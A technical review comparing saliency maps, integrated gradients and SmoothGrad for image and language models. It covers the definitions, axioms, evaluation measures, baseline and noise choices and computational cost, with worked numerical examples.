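# Comparing saliency maps, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients on criteria for a good explanation

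## Saliency maps, integrated gradients and smoothed gradients: what they compute

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They take a trained model and one input and return a score for each input feature, representing that feature's contribution to the output. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes this as assigning credit or blame to the input features, and lists it alongside other kinds of explanation, such as logical rules extracted from a network or examples that resemble the input.

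Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". The network receives a picture as a list of pixel values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and computes a class score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An attribution for "gazelle" gives every pixel a number for its part in the gazelle score. These numbers form a heatmap when they are laid out in the shape of the picture.

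Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that each feature has an unknown attribution score but there is only one output to explain, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit. Every method therefore uses a further principle to choose among them. Saliency maps, integrated gradients (IG) and smoothed gradients (SmoothGrad, or SG) use different principles, but all three work from the gradient, the list of partial derivatives that gives how fast the class score rises or falls as each pixel changes by a tiny amount. The claim that IG and SG do better than the plain saliency map on "sensitivity" and related criteria needs testing.

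### Where each method takes the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the saliency map for deep image classifiers. They wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the class score, and they began from the easy case of a linear score, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any one picture, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score at the picture:

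$$\mathrm{SM}_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the three channels. The formula above keeps the sign, as later comparisons of the three methods do. Simonyan and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels could locate an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, their maps led to a 46.4% error rate without any training on object positions, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

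Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, came to IG from another direction. They wrote down properties that any attribution ought to have and looked for a method that has them. Theirs needs a second input, the baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of information; for pictures they suggest a black image. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature travelled:

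$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues put the cost at 20 to 300 gradient calls per explanation.

The complaint behind SG was visual. Saliency maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply over very small distances. They shifted a picture by a step too small for the eye to notice and plotted the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The network classified every picture on the path correctly, yet the derivatives changed markedly. If so, the value at any single point carries little information and a local average should carry more. They therefore add Gaussian noise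 to the picture $n$ times and average the resulting gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They judged that this helps by looking at the maps. Across a random sample of 200 images, they found SG more visually coherent than the saliency map or IG, but they conceded that no ground truth existed for a numerical test. They also left open the possibility that the speckle accurately shows how the network decides, in which case smoothing would remove real information.

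Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that SG, averaged over all possible noise, equals the plain gradient of the model obtained by blurring the original with Gaussian noise of the same width. An SG map therefore describes the blurred model exactly, but is informative about the original only to the extent that the two models are similar.

### A function that levels off

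The three methods can give different results even on a network with a single input. Sundararajan and colleagues use $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a standard building block of image networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. This simplifies to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, so the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Between the baseline $x = 0$ and the input $x = 2$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and since there is only one feature, it accounts for the whole rise.

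The slope of $f$ at 2 is zero, so the saliency map gives the feature a score of 0. The output is saturated, meaning the feature has already raised it as high as it will go, and a derivative measures only the effect of a further small change. Sundararajan and colleagues also blame saturation for gradient maps of photographs that concentrate on irrelevant pixels, and use a picture of a fireboat as their example.

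For IG, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, which is 2, gives 1, the same as the change in output.

SG averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. The slope is 1 below 1 and 0 elsewhere. With noise of standard deviation 1, a copy of the input 2 falls below 1 with probability 0.159, so the score is 0.159, or 0.317 after multiplication by the input. With 50 copies, about eight fall below 1, and the estimate of the score before multiplication typically varies by about 0.05 from run to run.

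Repeating the arithmetic at other points shows how much this result depends on the example. The last row of the table uses a function that four ReLU units can compute. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1 until $x = 3$, and falls back to 0 at $x = 4$.

| Function and input, baseline 0 | Change in output | Saliency map | SG, σ = 1 | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) at x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.5 |
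| min(x, 1) at x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.159 | 1 |
| min(x, 1) at x = 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.023 | 1 |
| Plateau between 1 and 3, at x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The SG score shrinks as the input moves further past the bend, because fewer noisy copies reach the slope. On the plateau, the score at $x = 2$ is zero at every noise level, because noisy copies reach the rising and falling edges equally often and the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel. Smilkov and colleagues designed SG to reduce speckle, and any help it gives with saturation is a side effect that depends on the shape of the function near the input.

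### Linear models and multiplication by the input

On a linear model $f(x) = w^T x + b$, the three methods differ only by a factor of $x_i - x'_i$. The slope with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so the saliency map and SG, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input, both give $w_i$, while IG gives $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$. Apart from this factor, a test cannot distinguish the methods on a linear model, or on a network that behaves like one both between the baseline and the input and across the noisy copies. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, restrict their comparison to non-linear models for this reason.

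This happens with real networks. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) tested a shallow classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and all the methods in their study behaved alike on it. The classifier's output was close to a sum of separate contributions from each word.

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the attribution measures. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is the right guide for deciding where to put the next dollar. Suppose the investor holds 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. Of the resulting 115,000 dollars, 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second,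 so the ranking reverses. Ancona and colleagues call the raw gradient a local attribution and its product with the input a global one. The units also differ, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes in a discussion of geoscience models, because a gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input and a contribution in units of output.

A raw saliency map and IG in its usual form are therefore different quantities. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), the main source for the claim under test, avoids this mismatch by reporting local and global forms separately. Its local form of IG is the average gradient without the multiplication, which is 0.5 in the example at $x = 2$. Multiplication also has a drawback. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if black has the value zero, a map multiplied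 by the image can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

### Three properties called sensitivity

The literature attaches the word "sensitivity" to at least three properties, and a method can do well on one while failing another.

Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom, Sensitivity(a). If an input and its baseline differ in exactly one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The saliency map violates it, and $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ is the proof. SG does not satisfy it in general either, as the plateau shows, although it passes on $\min(x, 1)$. IG always satisfies it, because IG has a stronger property, completeness:

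$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This follows from applying the fundamental theorem of calculus along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and it holds for networks built from the usual components. It also implies Sensitivity(a). If the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, every other feature scores zero because its value doesn't change along the line, so the score of the feature that differs equals the entire change in output.

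All three methods satisfy two related axioms, sensitivity(b) and implementation invariance. Sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. The methods meet it because the derivative with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients satisfy it, IG does too because it is computed from gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that do. The axiomatic case for IG therefore rests on completeness and what follows from it, and these axioms give SmoothGrad no advantage over the plain gradient.

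Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with both baselines at 0 and the input at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, IG credits the whole output to $x_1$. A method from economics, which averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be switched on, gives each of them 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. They prove that IG is the only method that integrates gradients along a single path and always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts such results as support for IG but adds that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

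Ancona and colleagues gave the word a second use. An attribution satisfies sensitivity-*n* if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when one removes those features, which for them means setting the values to zero:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_S = 0]}) \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ of } n \text{ features}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of feature $i$. When $n$ equals the total number of features, sensitivity-$n$ is completeness with a baseline of zero. No gradient-based method in their study can satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for all $n$ unless the model is linear. For example, let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ with both inputs at 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both features lowers the output to 0, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1,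 which is impossible if both are 0.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method complies by correlating summed scores with output changes over a hundred random sets of features for each value of $n$. They recommend IG, among other methods, for capturing the joint effect of many features. The study included the gradient multiplied by the input but not SG. It also excluded saliency maps, because absolute values hide evidence against a class. Its results therefore compare IG with the multiplied gradient, but not with saliency maps or SG.

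The max-sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues measures instability as the largest change in the attribution when the input moves within a small radius, so lower is better. They acknowledge that a method that returned the same scores for every picture would get a perfect score of zero.

The worked example shows how much these meanings differ. If the input moves by up to 0.5 either way from $x = 2$, the slope stays at zero, so the saliency map has a perfect max-sensitivity of 0 even though it violates Sensitivity(a) at that point. The SG score changes by as much as 0.150. The order reverses near the bend. At $x = 1.1$ with a radius of 0.2, the saliency map jumps from 0 to 1, while IG changes by at most 0.1 and SG by at most 0.08. Smoothing helps where the slope changes abruptly, and if Smilkov and colleagues are right about fluctuating derivatives, image networks have such places almost everywhere.

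### The papers behind the claim

In a 2019 NeurIPS paper, Yeh and colleagues scored the plain gradient and IG, each with and without smoothing, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). They measured max-sensitivity and infidelity, which is the mean squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the actual change. A claim based on this paper that IG or SG is "better on sensitivity" means that its explanations are more stable, not that it satisfies the sensitivity axiom, which plain gradients violate.

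The other citation, "Wang et al.", could refer to any of three papers from 2020 and 2021 that test different things and whose first author is Zifan Wang of Carnegie Mellon University. *Interpreting Interpretations* measured how removing the highest-scored pixels from a picture, or adding them to a blank one, changes the output, and whether equal shares of the score account for equal changes in output. It found no method that was best on both removal and addition. That paper gives little support to the claim in its general form.

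Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, studied why gradient-based maps look sharper on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They explain the sharpness by how closely gradients line up with the model's decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where its answer switches from one class to another. This explanation is more about differences between models than about how the three methods rank. *Smoothed Geometry* comes closest to max-sensitivity, because it also examines how much an attribution changes when the input barely does. Yeh and colleagues drew the small changes at random, whereas in *Smoothed Geometry* an attacker searches for the changes that distort the map most.

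## Settings to fix before comparing the three methods

The formulas for the three methods leave several settings open, and changing some of them affects the scores as much as switching methods does. A fair comparison uses the same settings for all three methods where possible, with a reason given for each exception.

### Logits or probabilities

Most image classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the raw class scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, known as logits, into probabilities $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that add up to 1:

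$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i}}$$

A researcher can explain either the logit or the probability of a class. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. With the terms rearranged, their result is:

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = y_c \sum_{i \neq c} y_i \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} \right)$$

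The logit gradient measures how much each pixel raises the "gazelle" logit, while the probability gradient measures how much it raises that logit relative to those of rival classes, giving more weight to more likely rivals. A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount therefore has a non-zero logit gradient but a probability gradient of zero.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour explaining probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all the logit gradients but none of the probabilities, so two networks that give identical probabilities can have very different logit maps. However, probability gradients vanish when the network is confident. With two classes, the probability gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $y_c(1 - y_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.0099 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%. Lerma and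 Lucas therefore suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients and probabilities for path methods such as IG, which also collect gradients from points where the network is less confident.

The same factor distorts SG maps of the probability. With two classes and equal logit gradients, a noisy copy to which the network assigns a probability of 50% counts about 25 times as much as one at 99%, so the map mostly reflects the copies on which the network is unsure.

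Measurements have not settled whether to use logits or softmax probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that integration-based methods, the family that includes IG, did better on logits, contrary to Lerma and Lucas's advice. For gradient-based methods, neither output was consistently better. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still describes the choice as debated. For a comparison that includes the plain saliency map, logits are the safer common setting because a confident prediction does not by itself shrink their gradients. The difference between the logits of the top two classes is a good second setting to run, since a shift common to all logits cancels out.

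### Multiplication by the input

Some of the differences between the saliency map and IG on $\min(x, 1)$ arise because IG multiplies by the input and the saliency map doesn't. At $x = 0.5$, multiplying the saliency map by the input lowers its score from 1 to 0.5, the same as IG's. At $x = 2$, the multiplied saliency map is still 0 while IG gives 1, because IG integrates along the path.

The two main papers behind the claim differ in when they multiply maps by the input. Yeh and colleagues report multiplied scores for all three datasets. They also report unmultiplied scores for MNIST only, because they say the effect of changing a pixel value makes more sense for greyscale images than for colour ones. Wang and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretations*, multiply every saliency map and SG map by the input. "Saliency map" therefore means the gradient in Yeh's unmultiplied MNIST results, and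 the gradient times the input in Yeh's other results and throughout *Interpreting Interpretations*. Both differ from the maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which show the absolute value of the gradient.

There are two ways to multiply SG by the input. One is to average the gradients, then multiply by the clean input. The other, which is the formula in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), is to multiply each gradient by its own noisy copy before averaging. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ with noise of standard deviation 1, averaging first gives 0.317 and multiplying first gives 0.075. The second number is smaller because the gradient is nonzero only for noisy copies below 1, so multiplying first uses those low values instead of 2.

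Preprocessing also affects the scores. Many programs subtract the average colour from a picture before passing it to the network, so zero represents the average colour instead of black. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives pixels of the average colour a score of zero.

Multiplied scores are easy to misread. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says people often wrongly believe that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. IG gives a score of 1 at $x = 2$, yet raising $x$ to 3 does not change the output.

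### Signed or absolute scores

A gradient's sign shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score, but not whether the pixel's current value supports the class. Suppose a network recognises a black stroke on white paper. Brightening the stroke lowers the class score, so its gradient is negative even though the stroke is the evidence for the class. Taking absolute values is a reasonable remedy for the plain gradient, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on it. Integrated gradients (IG) depended on it less, and the benchmark then used absolute scores for gradient-based methods and signed scores for IG.

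For IG the sign does carry information, because a positive score means moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output. Taking absolute values loses this information and also breaks completeness. Scores of 0.8 and −0.3 add up to an output change of 0.5, but their absolute values add up to 1.1.

In colour pictures, a pixel's score can depend on whether the absolute value is taken before or after combining the channels. Suppose a pixel's three channels score 3, −3 and 0. Simonyan's rule keeps the largest absolute value, which is 3, whereas *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds up the channels before taking the absolute value, which gives 0.

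Taking absolute values affects any test that ranks pixels. Wang and colleagues remove and add only pixels with positive scores, and absolute values would mix in pixels that count against the class. Absolute values also change the outcome of the weight-randomisation test, so a comparison should state whether it used signed or absolute values, and ideally report results for both.

### The baseline for integrated gradients

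The choice of baseline can change IG's attribution completely. On $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, IG gives 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1. Completeness holds both times, because the output rises by 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ and does not change between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The user therefore cannot use completeness to decide which baseline is better.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the class score at the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than its difference from another prediction. The baseline of 1 fails this check. A blood sugar level of zero would also fail in a model that predicts a patient's risk, because that level is fatal and the predicted risk should be high. This example comes from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

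A baseline that passes the check can still give misleading scores, because any pixel with the baseline's colour scores exactly zero, as with Smilkov's black ball. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into the difference from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. Looking at the two parts separately helps to show whether a feature scored zero because it matches the baseline or because its accumulated gradient is zero, which means it had no net effect along the path.

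*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several replacements for the black image:

| Baseline | What speaks for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input | Every pixel differs from its baseline value | It still contains much information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Blurring resembles missing information as people see it | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get low scores |
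| Random noise | No colour is singled out | Some pixels match by chance, so one must average over many draws |
| Samples of training images | They reflect the data that the network learned from | Averaging over them needs more gradients to converge |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients (IG) over training images used as baselines. In a test on 1,000 pictures that removed the highest-scored pixels, training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A test may favour a baseline that replaces pixels in the same way, so this result could be circular. The article reporting these tests does not name a best baseline.

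Changing only the baseline can nearly double IG's score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet pictures with DiffID, which gives a map a higher score if adding its top pixels restores the output and deleting them lowers it. IG scored 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews the remedies proposed so far, which average over baselines, build sets of them or weight the candidates. These reduce the dependence on a single image, but the user must still decide which images to include.

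Recent guidance from applied fields bases the choice of baseline on the question the user wants to answer. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers it an advantage that an explicit baseline makes this question clear. Using an average state as the baseline helps explain why a prediction differs from the usual one, but the average of many weather patterns may be a pattern that never occurs, and the model's behaviour there may mean little. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), on detecting depression from brain recordings, ran IG with both a zero signal and random noise that matched the mean and variance of the training data, to see how stable the explanations were. Running two defensible baselines doubles the computation and shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

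### Baselines for text and transformers

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested the zero embedding as the baseline for text. But no token has that embedding, so the model never learned to treat it as missing text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem for a model trained to fill in masked tokens. Its baseline is the embedding of the mask token, which marked missing text throughout training. Autoregressive models, including most chatbots, predict each token from the ones before it and have no such token. Zero embeddings and padding tokens both lie outside what these models were trained to interpret.

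*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a token score computed from derivatives at the actual input with a version integrated along a path from a zero baseline. In language models, the integrated version gave worse attributions and took much more computation. The paper puts the worse attributions down to the part of the path that lies outside the data distribution. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, SG and IG for finding influential tokens in language models and vision-language models, and found IG the most reliable.

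The two studies used IG for different purposes and against different competitors, so neither refutes the other. But their results show that a ranking from image classifiers needs a new test before it is applied to language models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) shows one careful way to build a baseline for a vision-language model. It keeps the prompt template and special tokens, replaces the user's text with padding tokens, and replaces the picture with a black image. This keeps the baseline closer to a valid prompt, although the padding tokens are still unusual input for the model.

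### Steps along the path

IG's integral is approximated by a sum, which can be inaccurate when it has few terms. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 3$ with baseline 0, the true score is 1. With four steps, the midpoint rule samples the slope at 0.375, 1.125, 1.875 and 2.625. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.25 and the score is $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. With 50 steps, 17 points lie below 1, so the score is $3 \times 17/50 = 1.02$.

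Such errors show up in the completeness gap, which is the difference between the summed scores and the change in output. The gap is 0.25 with four steps and 0.02 with 50. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recommends increasing the number of steps until the gap is small compared with the output, and uses 500.

A small gap is necessary but does not guarantee accurate scores, since errors in different features can cancel. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) - \min(x_2, 1)$ with both inputs at 3, the true scores are 1 and −1. Four steps give 0.75 and −0.75, which still add up to the correct total of 0. Doubling the number of steps and checking whether individual scores change catches this kind of error.

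Published step counts vary widely. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8 steps, Wang and colleagues 50, and the EEG study 100. Eight steps may be enough for a smooth model, but only a check on that model can confirm it.

### Noise in integrated-gradients maps

IG maps of photographs often contain speckle outside the object, even with many steps. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace part of this speckle to the straight path. At each step, the change in output depends only on the component of the gradient along the path, and they found that the full gradient was about ten times larger than this component. Most of what IG adds at each step is therefore positive and negative pixel scores that cancel when summed across pixels. Because the gradients are correlated from one step to the next, these scores don't fully cancel within each pixel, and irrelevant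 pixels accumulate non-zero scores.

Kapishnikov and colleagues' remedy, Guided IG, changes the integration path. At each step it finds the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, typically the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values, and moves only these towards their values in the input, so pixels with steep gradients change later. The method still satisfies completeness, and they report that it outperformed related methods in nearly every experiment.

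The figures in *Spectral Integrated Gradients* put that advantage in proportion. They also include a third path, which that paper proposes and which brings in coarse image structure before fine detail. Higher DiffID scores are better:

| Path | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral path | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

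Guided IG does clearly better than the straight line with a zero image as the baseline, and slightly worse with a blurred copy. The spectral path varies least, but these results come from its inventors, who tested only one network, ResNet18. A new path is worth trying when IG maps are noisy, though a better baseline may bring much of the same improvement.

### Noise level and sample count for SmoothGrad

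SG needs a noise level and a number of copies. More copies are better, but neither a higher nor a lower noise level is better in general. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ with noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error with 50 copies is 0.052, about a third of the score. Using 200 copies halves it to 0.026, and reducing it to 5% of the score takes about 2,100 copies. Running SG twice with different random numbers shows how large this error is on a real network.

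The noise level changes the quantity that SG estimates. At the same point, the exact score is 0.023 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 0.159 with 1 and 0.309 with 2. Using more copies does not remove these differences, and SG has no measure like the completeness gap for choosing between the noise levels.

The noise is probably too weak if the SG map is almost the same as the saliency map, and too strong if the network no longer recognises the noisy copies. SG is the gradient of a blurred version of the model, so a simple way to check how much the blurred model differs from the original is to compare the average class score over the noisy copies with the score of the clean picture.

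Wang and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the pixel range because that level appeared to work best in the original SmoothGrad paper, where Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. Yeh and colleagues shift each pixel by a uniformly random amount within a radius of 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.115. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Wang's standard deviation is about 1.7 times as large. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, no copy within 0.2 of the input reaches the sloped part, so SG with Yeh's noise gives 0, the same as the saliency map.

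### Normalisation

The three methods produce scores of different sizes, so a measure that depends on size will rank the methods partly by the scale of their scores. Halving every score in a map halves its max-sensitivity without making the explanation more stable in any useful sense. Yeh and colleagues therefore scale every map to length 1 before measuring max-sensitivity.

Scaling each map to length 1 solves the problem of units but exaggerates changes in very small gradients. Suppose the gradient changes from (0.001, 0) to (0, 0.001) when the input moves slightly. The raw change is 0.0014, which hardly matters. After scaling, it is 1.41, as large as a change from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A map of zeros, such as the saliency map of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, cannot be scaled to length 1. Scaling can therefore make saturated networks look unstable, so it helps to report how many maps were close to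 zero.

Before measuring infidelity, Yeh and colleagues multiply each map by the number that minimizes its infidelity. This removes part of IG's advantage, because scores of the right size no longer improve a method's result. In the example at $x = 2$ with noise of standard deviation 1, SG predicts that removing the feature lowers the output by 0.317, when the actual drop is 1. Multiplying SG's map by 3.15 corrects the prediction, but the saliency map's score is 0 and stays 0 whatever the multiplier.

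*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps scores at the 99th percentile for display, so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the picture. A numerical test should use the uncapped scores.

### The published settings and their cost

The two papers differ on nearly every setting:

| Setting | Yeh and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Averages over 50 from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 9,600 from ImageNet |
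| Saliency map | Gradient (MNIST only) and gradient times input | Gradient times input |
| IG | Zero baseline | Black baseline, 50 steps |
| SG | Uniform noise of radius 0.2, 200 copies | Gaussian noise at 20%, 50 copies |
| Scaling | Length 1 for max-sensitivity, best multiplier for infidelity | Pixel ranks, and shares of the total positive score |

Their findings could differ because of any of the settings in these rows, as well as because of the measures. Computing both measures on the same maps would show which method scores best on each.

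Cost is easiest to count in gradient evaluations, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A saliency map needs one, IG one per step and SG one per noisy copy. Applying SG to IG, as Yeh and colleagues also did, multiplies the two counts. Measuring max-sensitivity raises the bill further, because they estimate it from 50 random points near each picture and every point needs its own map:

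| Method | Gradients per map | Gradients per picture for max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 | 51 |
| IG, 50 steps | 50 | 2,550 |
| SG, 50 copies | 50 | 2,550 |
| SG, 200 copies | 200 | 10,200 |
| SG applied to IG, 200 copies and 50 steps | 10,000 | 510,000 |

IG and SG can process their steps or copies in parallel, so running time on a GPU grows more slowly than the number of steps or copies. Guided IG needs about as many gradients as IG, but it must compute those for a single picture one after another because each step depends on the previous step's gradient.

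## How infidelity and max-sensitivity are defined and computed

Yeh and colleagues evaluate an attribution with two measures, and lower is better for both. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution's scores predict the change in the output when much of the input changes. Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores themselves can shift when the input barely changes.

### Infidelity

Suppose a method gives the features of an input $x$ the scores $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N)$. A perturbation $I$ is a list of amounts to subtract from the features, so the perturbed input is $x - I$. If the scores are slopes, the output should fall by $I^T\phi = \sum_i I_i \phi_i$. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between this predicted fall and the actual one:

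$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^T\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The mean runs over a probability distribution of perturbations, which the tester has to choose.

To estimate infidelity, a program computes the map once and then draws random perturbations $I$. For each one, it runs the model on $x - I$, subtracts the actual fall in output from the predicted fall, and squares the result. The estimate is the average of these squares. Yeh and colleagues drew 1,000 perturbations per picture. The model's outputs on the perturbed pictures do not depend on the attribution, so every method in a comparison can use the same 1,000 runs. Sharing the runs also prevents differences between random draws from favouring one method.

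Infidelity developed from Ancona and colleagues' test of sensitivity-$n$. Yeh and colleagues allow any random perturbation, not just setting features to zero, and replace the correlation with the squared error, which is easier to minimise. The squared error depends on the size of the scores and the units of the output. Doubling every logit also doubles the gradients and quadruples infidelity, so values from different networks are not comparable.

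Infidelity can be worked out by hand for the function $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, with a perturbation of 1 or 2 with equal probability. Subtracting 1 leaves the output at 1, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 0, so the output falls by 0 and 1. A score of $\phi$ predicts falls of $\phi$ and $2\phi$, so its infidelity is $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\phi - 1)^2$. In this example, the IG score is the average gradient between a baseline of 0 and the input, without multiplication by the input, and SG uses noise of standard deviation 1.

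| Method | Score | Predicted falls | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| SG | 0.159 | 0.159 and 0.317 | 0.246 |
| IG, average gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.125 |
| Best possible | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.10 |

IG predicts the effect of the larger perturbation exactly, because that perturbation ends at IG's baseline, but it predicts a fall of 0.5 for the smaller one, which has no effect. Even the best score, a compromise between the two perturbations, has an infidelity of 0.10, because no single slope gives both a fall of 0 for a step of 1 and a fall of 1 for a step of 2.

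The value 0.4 follows from Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues, which gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity for any distribution of perturbations:

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^T]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I I^T\, \mathrm{IG}(x, I)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}(x, I)$ is the average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$, and $I I^T$ is the table of all products $I_i I_j$. With one feature, $I I^T$ is $I^2$, whose mean is $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$. The average slope is 0 between 1 and 2, and 0.5 between 0 and 2. The second expectation is therefore $(1 \times 0 + 4 \times 0.5)/2 = 1$, and $\phi^* = 1/2.5 = 0.4$.

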